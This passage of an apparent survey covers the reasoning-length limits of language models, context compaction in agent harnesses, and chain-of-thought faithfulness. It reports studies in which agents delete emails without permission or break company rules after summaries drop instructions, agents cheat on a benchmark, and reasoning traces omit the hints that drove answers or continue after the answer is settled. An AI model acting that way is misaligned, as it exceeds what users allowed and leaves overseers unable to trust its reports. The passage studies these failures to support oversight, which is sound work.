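Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the limit comes from attention itself and that more reasoning cannot overcome it. In their main task, models rearrange 8, 12 or 16 elements into a given order by swapping neighbors. They estimate that the models' success rate falls to 50% after 19 to 31 steps, and they recommend that agents use ordinary software for longer tasks that require exact results.

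Their error model lets the chance of a mistake grow with the number of steps already taken:

$$\epsilon(d)=\epsilon_0+\gamma\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the basic error rate, $\gamma$ measures how quickly attention degrades, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier states well. If any mistake is fatal, the chance of completing $m$ steps is at most

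$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0-\frac{\gamma m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right).$$

For GPT-4o they use 0.02, 0.15 and 150, so the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The predicted success rate is then 78% after 10 steps, 50% after 22, 34% after 30 and 10% after 50, and the curve fits their measurements of GPT-4o well. Cutting the window of Llama 3.3 70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28 steps, which is good evidence that window size was not the constraint.

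The theoretical bound is much less convincing. For a model with $H$ attention heads, each with vectors of $d_h$ numbers, and a context of $L$ tokens, it limits the number of states the model can track to

$$|\mathcal S|\le c\cdot2^{\,H\log_2(L/H)\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. With commonly cited guesses about GPT-4o's design, the exponent is about 11,275 bits. One arrangement of 16 elements takes 44 bits, and even the full record of 50 arrangements takes only 2,212. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the task stays within the bound. So the bound cannot explain the failures.

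They point instead to an assumption behind it, that each head can give useful weight to only about $\sqrt L$ positions, or roughly 360 for 128,000 tokens. But a model that writes out each arrangement needs to read only the latest one, which takes a few dozen tokens. The assumption also only summarizes how attention tends to spread, and nobody has derived it from the design of transformers. Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five cups through any number of swaps if it writes down the arrangements.

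The evidence that the horizon depends on architecture is weak too. The horizon grows with $\sqrt{d_hH}$ in four open models, but two have 7 or 8 billion weights and two have 70 or 72 billion, so anything else that improves with size would fit about as well. Guo and colleagues also trained one small model on 5,000 correct solutions and gained only 3.2 points, but they acknowledge that larger models and more data might do better.

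Results on other tasks contradict the idea of a general horizon more directly. Guo and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's horizon at 29 steps, but in Sinha and colleagues' test, which set a stricter standard of 80%, the same model kept a correct running total for over 100 steps. GPT-5 exceeded 2,000 steps in that test. The horizon therefore describes how certain models did on certain tasks, not a limit on transformers in general.

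The practical advice is better supported. The main models scored 86% to 94% with an exact solver, compared with 24% to 42% by written reasoning alone, and GPT-4o's cost per correct answer fell from 8.9 to 2.1 cents. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tools, because the solver found the solution in addition to tracking the state, whereas an agent usually has to write or choose the right program first. Still, a three-line program that adds up stock changes will remain accurate after 30 of them.

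### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had already started a public argument about what such failures mean in June 2025. It reported tests of reasoning models on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 8 disks take 255.

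Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with 5 disks and almost never with 8 or more. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning and in carrying out exact steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected on several grounds:

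- Long solutions could exceed the models' output limits, and some models said they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the test still counted these cases as failures.
- When asked for a program that prints the solution, several models did very well with 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had run too few trials for firm statistics.

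The objection to the river-crossing puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The output limit explains much less. At Lawsen's corrected figure of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits in the 64,000 available, while one for 8 disks takes 2,550. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they misjudged how much they could write. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

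Compounding errors alone don't explain the collapse either. If a model solves a 31-move puzzle 95% of the time, its accuracy per move is about 99.8%, and at that rate it should solve a 255-move puzzle about two-thirds of the time. The error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On river crossings that have a solution, it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but had the most trouble with 5 pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution was a poor guide to its difficulty.

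Both sides were partly right. The models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves in text, even when given the method. But the program for 15 disks solves a puzzle of 32,767 moves, and an agent that can run programs has no reason to write those moves out in text. The Hanoi program is a textbook example, though, so a model may have memorized it, and success with it is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems.

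### Longer jobs in 2026

None of these puzzle and running-total experiments included a model released in 2026, so they cannot show where today's models would fail. The long-context results of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that models have become far more reliable, though not perfect. Some of Fable 5.1's programming runs filled its window, which holds about 2,200 steps the size of those in the shop job. A model that was 99% accurate per step would have a one in four billion chance of completing all of them without a mistake.

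The formula $p^t$ treats every error as final, but Fable 5.1 did not need a run without mistakes, because a programming agent can run its code, see a test fail and try again. This works only for errors that produce a visible failure. If the shop's agent charges the old price for a mug, no test will fail unless one checks that price.

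## What is removed from the context and what replaces it

When a job no longer fits in the context window, the harness must remove text before the agent can continue. This limits what the agent can remember, but people may still be able to read the removed text if somebody kept a copy.

Persistence is how long information stays available to a given reader. The agent's memory is the text the model receives at its next call, plus any files it can open. The overseer's record is the text that somebody logged and can still read. Information can remain in one after it is gone from the other, as the table shows for a developer who oversees an agent.

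| | The developer can read it | The developer cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| The model still receives it | Requests, commands and tool outputs in an ordinary log | Reasoning that travels back to the model in encrypted form |
| The model no longer receives it | An old tool output that the application kept | Reasoning that the provider discarded without showing it |

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how Anthropic's server removes old text just before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's application keeps the full history. The developer's record can also disappear before the agent's own notes do. By default, OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days in a log that developers can view, and developers can switch this storage off. A note file on the agent's disk can easily last longer.

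### Shortening the shop job

Suppose the harness shortens the shop agent's 5,010-token context just before call 4. The table shows six ways to do this, all of which keep the 3,000 tokens of general instructions. The lengths of the placeholders, the summary and the separate call's answer are invented.

| Method | What changes | Tokens left | What the agent no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation to 4,500 tokens | The request and call 1 go | 4,490 | What the programmer asked for |
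| Dropping reasoning | The traces of calls 1 to 3 go | 4,580 | Why it edited the file |
| Masking | Short placeholders replace the error listing and the cart file | 3,730 | The text of the file |
| Compaction | A summary replaces everything after the instructions | 3,150 | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Note file with compaction | As above, but the note about refunds is also on disk | 3,150 | The note, until it opens the file |
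| Fresh model call | A separate call reads the cart file and returns a short answer | 4,210 | The text of the file |

Truncation, the crudest method, cuts the oldest text. Here that includes the request, and the agent can carry on only because its note happens to repeat the task.

Dropping reasoning leaves the commands, tool outputs and messages in place. The note survives if the agent wrote it with a planning tool, but not if it appeared only in the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes this method for conversations with models such as GPT-5.5, where each step's input and output carry over but its reasoning does not. Anthropic's default depends on the model, and some models keep all earlier reasoning. If a developer turns on clearing without choosing how many turns of reasoning to keep, only the latest turn keeps its reasoning. Tool results do not end a turn, so all five calls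 of the shop job belong to one turn, and the agent would lose its reasoning only when the programmer wrote again. Keeping old reasoning helped slightly in the file-lock task.

Masking replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder. By default, Anthropic's version starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the three most recent tool uses. The old commands stay visible, so the shop agent could find the command that printed the cart file and run it again. Rerunning a command would not recover the error listing, because the agent has since changed the code. Masking interrupts prompt caching, so developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time.

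In compaction, when the context reaches a threshold, the harness has a model summarize the work so far and continues from the summary. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. With the standard prompt, the summary should cover the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps, and the user's constraints and preferences. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version that runs on the company's servers and can keep the latest turns word for word.

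OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". According to earlier documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user's messages stay word for word, and the item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A developer who still has the old messages can read them but can't check what the item retains from them.

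Note files let an agent save information before the harness removes it. Anthropic's system warns the model when the context approaches the clearing threshold, so it can write down what it needs. In Anthropic's internal tests on search tasks, clearing old text improved performance by 29%, and adding memory files raised the gain to 39%. However, the agent has to open these files at the right time.

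### Masking compared with summaries

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested masking and summaries on 500 real programming problems. Masking kept the ten latest tool outputs. The summary method condensed 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Everything kept | Masking | Summaries |
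|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

The solve rates are uncertain by about four points either way, so most of the differences between them mean little. The savings are much clearer, with both methods cutting the cost by 40% to 60% in four of the five rows. In the last row, Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer problems under both methods, so the savings can come with a lower solve rate.

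Masking works well here because tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step. It also keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands. Writing summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost, and summaries sometimes made the agent work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop, but they did not test this directly.

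The best settings also depended on the harness. When the researchers switched to another harness, OpenHands, masking with the same ten-step limit did much worse, and they had to raise the limit to 58 steps to match the summaries. On 50 of the problems, they also tried masking first and summarizing only after many more steps, which cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

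### Stronger models on longer jobs

Both methods always kept the original request in the context, but many deployed agents replace it along with everything else. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of compaction with newer models and much longer jobs. In one benchmark, PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce a research paper's results by writing the code itself. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with compaction at 160,000 tokens.

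| What the harness does | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The same, but without the old reasoning | 0.43 | About the same |
| A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The full history also goes into a file | About the same | 0.24 |

None of these changes made a clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6. No method clearly beat the ordinary summary for any model, so a developer has little to gain from a more elaborate method, which can do much worse with a particular model. The evidence is limited because each PaperBench figure comes from at most six runs.

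Compaction timing mattered only for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score rose from 0.38 to about 0.60 when the threshold was 260,000 tokens or more. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold from 160,000 to 380,000, although the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run at 160,000.

Salle and colleagues attribute this stability to the design of the benchmarks. The goal never changes, and the agent's work is on disk, so after a compaction the agent can check its files to see how far it has got. The shop agent could likewise see from the cart file that it had already corrected the discount, but not that the programmer had asked it to leave the refund code alone.

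### Keeping long text outside the window

An agent can also avoid loading a long text in the first place. In the method that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, propose, the harness stores the text as a variable in a Python program and works in steps:

1. The main model receives only a description of the variable, such as its length and first few words.
2. It writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces.
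3. The code can pass each piece to a fresh model call, with its own empty context.
4. The answers go into other variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of what the code prints.
5. The loop ends when the code stores a final answer.

For the shop, a short program could call a model separately for each of a thousand files, with a fresh context each time, to check whether the file uses the cart total. At 900 tokens per file, the calls would process 900,000 tokens, but the main context would receive only a list of file names.

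The table compares this method with others on GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token context window. Fresh calls used the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the average cost.

| Method | Questions about program code (23K–4.2M tokens) | Questions on 1,000 documents (6M–11M) | Counting over nearly every line (131K) | Comparing nearly every pair of entries (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
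| All text in the window | 24.0, $0.13 | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Text in a variable, no fresh calls | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Text in a variable, with fresh calls | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |

On the 1,000 documents, most of the gain over summaries came from moving the text out of the context window. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored higher still, at 94.0. Fresh calls mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every line or pair.

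The comparison is somewhat unfair to summaries because a very small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them. The last column is also weak evidence about summaries, because its texts fit easily into GPT-5's window and so probably were never summarized. The score of 0.1 is the same as GPT-5's own.

The method also depends on how well the model programs. Letting fresh calls start further calls raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task to 76.0, but did not help Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors. Some runs became very expensive when the model struggled to find an answer. The method spreads the record over many calls, so an overseer reading a log of the main context would see the program that launched a thousand calls, but not what each call read and answered.

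### Instructions that summaries leave out

Summaries can omit rules the agent is supposed to follow without changing its benchmark score. In ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, the request includes three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no building on the original program. Salle and colleagues checked which rules each summary still contained. The summarization prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The loss varied by model, from 0.51 rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

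The agents that cheated began cheating before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why they started. An agent already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

The study also covered 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, with 269 instructions given before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these instructions. Only 6% of descriptions of what to build were lost, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A description of the product helps the agent decide on the next step, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the refund code" has no effect on most steps.

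Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user gave permission. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. The missing instruction was therefore not the only problem, as the summary could also describe the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting which to delete.

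Across a larger set of tests, the methods Wang and colleagues compared kept only 17% of such instructions on average, far below the 81% in the real programming sessions. The 17% figure is probably too low for a leading agent on a single project, because they used mostly small open models and inserted instructions into long conversations that were often about something else. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the inserted instructions. On one set of conversations, the better summarizers kept about 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000.

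Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the effect of the summary from that of the agent. Seven models received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full history in the context, none of them broke the rule. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. They broke it in 38% of the cases where the summary omitted the rule and in none where the summary kept it.

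In a smaller test with five company rules, Chen swapped the summaries between models. DeepSeek's model broke the rules in 93% of cases after reading its own summaries but in only 13% after reading GLM's. The summarizer therefore mattered more than the agent's own tendency to follow rules. Chen limited these summaries to 15 words, and when the limit was raised to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%.

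Violations of rules specific to one company rose the most, by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not reading out secret keys, which the models often follow without being told.

The remedy is fairly simple because a rule is short and does not need summarizing. When Chen put the rules in the system message, which holds general instructions and is never compacted by the harness, compaction caused no additional violations. Adding the rule again after every compaction took about 47 tokens and also brought violations down to zero. Developers can use either method only for rules they know in advance. For instructions that users give while the agent is working, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of the instructions, which preserved over 90% of them. According to the forum thread, OpenAI keeps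 user messages word for word, which should have a similar effect.

Lost instructions can also mislead an overseer who has a complete record. Suppose the log of the shop job contains "don't touch the refund code" and, 300 calls later, an edit to the refund code. It looks as if the agent disobeyed, but if a summary had dropped the instruction in between, it wasn't in the model's input when the model made the edit. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs the exact input to the call that produced the edit, or at least a list of what the harness had removed by then. Anthropic's interface helps by reporting how many tool results and turns of reasoning it cleared for each response.

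### A secret word with nowhere to go

In the game of Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses letters. A model that plays the host can choose "jazz" in its reasoning, but if the harness discards that reasoning after the turn, the word is gone. The conversation contains only the pattern of blanks and the letters guessed so far. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that an agent with only this public text cannot guarantee two things at once:

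- Secrecy: until the rules give the word away, more than one word fits the conversation.
- Consistency: all the agent's replies fit the one word it chose at the start.

Suppose the board shows "_AT" and both CAT and BAT are still possible. The player guesses C. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent answers yes. The public text is the same whichever word the agent chose, so $p$ is the same too:

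$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{CAT})+P(\text{correct}\mid\text{BAT})=p+(1-p)=1.$$

The agent cannot be certain to answer correctly in both cases. Random answers don't help, and a larger model faces the same equation.

The argument assumes that either word could be the secret. An agent that always picks CAT needs no memory, because it can pick CAT again on every turn. A model that strongly favors one word could therefore sometimes pass a consistency test without remembering anything.

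Baldelli and colleagues tested real models by stopping each game after four turns and copying the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the agent for the secret word. In each of the others they asked about one of five words that fitted the board, with questions such as "Is the secret word 'jazz'?" The agent passed if it had not given the word away and said yes only to the word it had revealed when asked. In a second task, the agent played a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the share of 50 games that two of the models passed with each kind of memory.

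| What the agent keeps between turns | Hangman: GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman: Qwen3 235B | Illness: GPT-OSS 120B | Illness: Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 12% | 12% | 26% | 14% |
| The conversation and Mem0, a searchable memory | 6% | 8% | 50% | 18% |
| All its reasoning | 82% | 98% | 54% | 82% |
| A private note, updated when the agent decides | 72% | 78% | 50% | 26% |
| A private note, updated on every turn | 98% | 100% | 96% | 56% |

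Mem0 hardly helped in Hangman because it saves facts from the conversation, and the secret word had never appeared there. A private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed. The note worked best when the harness made the agent update it every turn, since an agent that decides when to update it may not write the word down. But the smaller Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the illness games with any kind of memory, often because it told the player the illness.

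The note is hidden only from the player. The harness inserts it as ordinary text into the model's instructions at every call, so anyone who runs the harness can read the word. Baldelli and colleagues warn that an agent can also use a hidden workspace for thoughts that are hard to examine unless the provider monitors the workspace. Whether an overseer can read the note therefore depends on their access to the harness and its logs.

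The overseer can even know more than the agent. If the provider logged the reasoning from the opening turn before removing it from the context, the log still contains "jazz". When the player gives up and asks for the word, the agent has to invent one that fits the board, but an overseer who reads the log can see that the agent originally chose "jazz".

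## Whether the trace reports what the model did

The provider's log of the Hangman game contains "jazz" because the model wrote the word down. Even a complete log contains only what the model wrote, and the filler-dot experiments showed that a model can work out part of an answer without writing it down. An overseer with a complete trace therefore still needs to know whether the model used the reasoning in it to reach its answer.

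### Clear, garbled and incomplete traces

Legibility is how well a reader can follow the trace as text. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reports what produced the answer or action. A reader can judge legibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness takes evidence about the model. In the shop example, the two could come apart in several ways:

- The agent writes a clear account of following the price through both functions, but it really recognized the bug from a similar one in its training data. The trace is legible and false.
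- The agent writes "fn fn disc twice 删 B" and then makes the right edit, which it could not have found without this note. The trace is hard to read, but it drives the action.
- Everything the agent writes about the functions is true, but it picked which one to edit because of a comment in the file that it never mentions. The trace is accurate but leaves out the deciding factor.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. A model that forgets to carry and writes that 17 + 25 = 32 has reported its mistake faithfully. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that a correct answer does not mean the trace before it is a valid derivation.

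### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they create one by adding a hint to the question. They then check whether the answer changes to match the hint and whether the hint appears in the trace.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in prompts to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

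In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the method to reasoning models, asking each question with and without a hint that gave away an answer and examining the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning models may still acknowledge hints more often than ordinary ones. In the research note *Inference-Time-Compute*, which used its own hints, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 points, so the rate on one set of hints is a poor guide to the rate on another.

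If the hint caused the answer, a trace that omits the hint is incomplete. The test does not show that the rest of the trace is false or had no effect on the answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the trace instead of the question. They collected 100 traces per question from a model with 175 billion weights, cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from the shortened trace. In another test, they inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there. For example, one question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

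The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | With a trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
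| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its trace for algebra questions but hardly at all for easy science questions. On logic questions, it followed the trace fairly often even though the trace did not help.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether this shows that larger models are less faithful, since the measure may partly track accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without the trace will give the same answer when someone cuts it.

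Among newer models, the results depend strongly on training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps one at a time and found that 74% to 88% were necessary for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, compared with under 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI normally hides the raw traces of its reasoning models, so the o4-mini steps were probably part of its visible answer.

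Removing a trace and replacing it with a wrong one can also give opposite impressions of whether a model relies on it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave four yes-or-no tasks to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism-spotting task, a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers. The models did not need a trace for that task but still followed a wrong one, much as the file-lock agents followed a swapped plan.

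### Resampling single steps

Editing a trace produces text that the model might never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by letting the model continue its own trace many times from different points. They measure the importance of a step $a_t$, written after the text $s_t$, by its advantage:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from just before the step, and $Q$ is the same chance when it continues from just after it. The researchers estimated each chance from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

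In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look alike, and readers have trouble telling such steps apart. Only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B were consequential on the main set of problems. Du and colleagues trained other models to identify consequential steps from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in traces with a right one.

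They also combined this method with a hint. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 stories in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model judged the author not in the wrong in 95% of cases, up from 37% without the hint.

A model may need a step even if the step has a low advantage. Suppose a model tracks the five cups and always writes each row correctly. Its chance of reaching the right answer is 100% from the start, so no row has any advantage, although the model needs every row. Du and colleagues acknowledge this difference between advantage and necessity. But they also found that reasoning mode raised the share of traces whose chance of success was high throughout, from 24% to 61%, and concluded that more problems were "effectively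 solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because the model may just have become more reliable at solving them in writing.

### Reading the answer from the activations

Cox and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgements, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

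They then pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented a fact in the trace to support it, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This shows directly that clear text can give a false reason, but the evidence comes from an artificial intervention in a small model. A reasoning model they also tested rarely changed its answer.

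In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in their traces. They used a probe, made the model answer immediately, and had another model predict the answer from the text so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the other model's predictions became accurate only later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

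Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate. A difference of zero means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference was smaller on the harder questions but still above zero.

Much of the later text in a trace is unnecessary for the answer. Stopping generation once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) shortened traces by up to 55% in a similar way in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open models and found that the most common mismatch was reasoning that continued after the model had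 settled on an answer.

Such text can mislead a reader about when the model settled on its answer and how sure it was. What it says about the subject may still be true, and some of it may be the model checking its first guess, which leaves the answer unchanged when that guess is right. Some of the visible doubt is also real, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large change, though not always at the same step.

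### The case against traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues use results like these to argue that a trace is not enough to explain a model's decision. Their argument has four parts:

1. A faithful explanation has to be sound, the conclusion has to depend on it, and it has to include all the relevant causes.
2. Traces often fail these conditions. Models leave out hints, and they correct mistakes without saying so. In one trace, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value, 13.
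3. The failures have a structural cause. A transformer computes many things in parallel, while a text gives one step after another. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate size of the sum, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits as in school.
4. People trust traces anyway. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

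They conclude that researchers should check traces against other evidence, especially in medicine, law and other areas where mistakes have serious consequences. They agree that traces still help people find errors and discuss a solution.

How many traces count as faithful depends heavily on how strictly one requires them to state all relevant causes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, the hint method classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. But for Llama-3.2-3B, in at least half of the flagged traces that they could examine further, training the model to forget one of the steps changed its answer, which shows that the step mattered. Even when a trace never mentions the hint, the hint can act through it by changing which arguments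 the model writes, and those arguments then change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled 128 traces per question and used them to estimate how often at least one trace in a smaller set would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma rose to nearly 90% with sets of 16. This is of limited help to an overseer, because an agent normally acts after writing only one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 did. For hints in hidden data or visual markers, more traces made little difference.

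The structural argument is sound for computation that fits in one forward pass, such as adding two small numbers, but weaker for long reasoning, which in a standard transformer has to pass through text.

### Harder clues

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested this difference directly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper argues that the earlier hints were so simple that a model had no reason to write about them. METR also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed its answers to the multiple-choice questions without any hint. It got 52 questions wrong on a first attempt and 16 of those right on a second. A test that attributes every such change to the hint will wrongly classify some honest traces as unfaithful.

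METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers and gave each model only the problems it had failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some contained the answer, and others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B to solve the clues without writing out any reasoning, to find out which clues required it.

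They then used two standards. The strict one required the trace to state that the model used the clue, while under the relaxed one it only had to show every major step in working the clue out. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7 to get 23. This trace is false about where the numbers came from but shows the calculation, so it meets only the relaxed standard.

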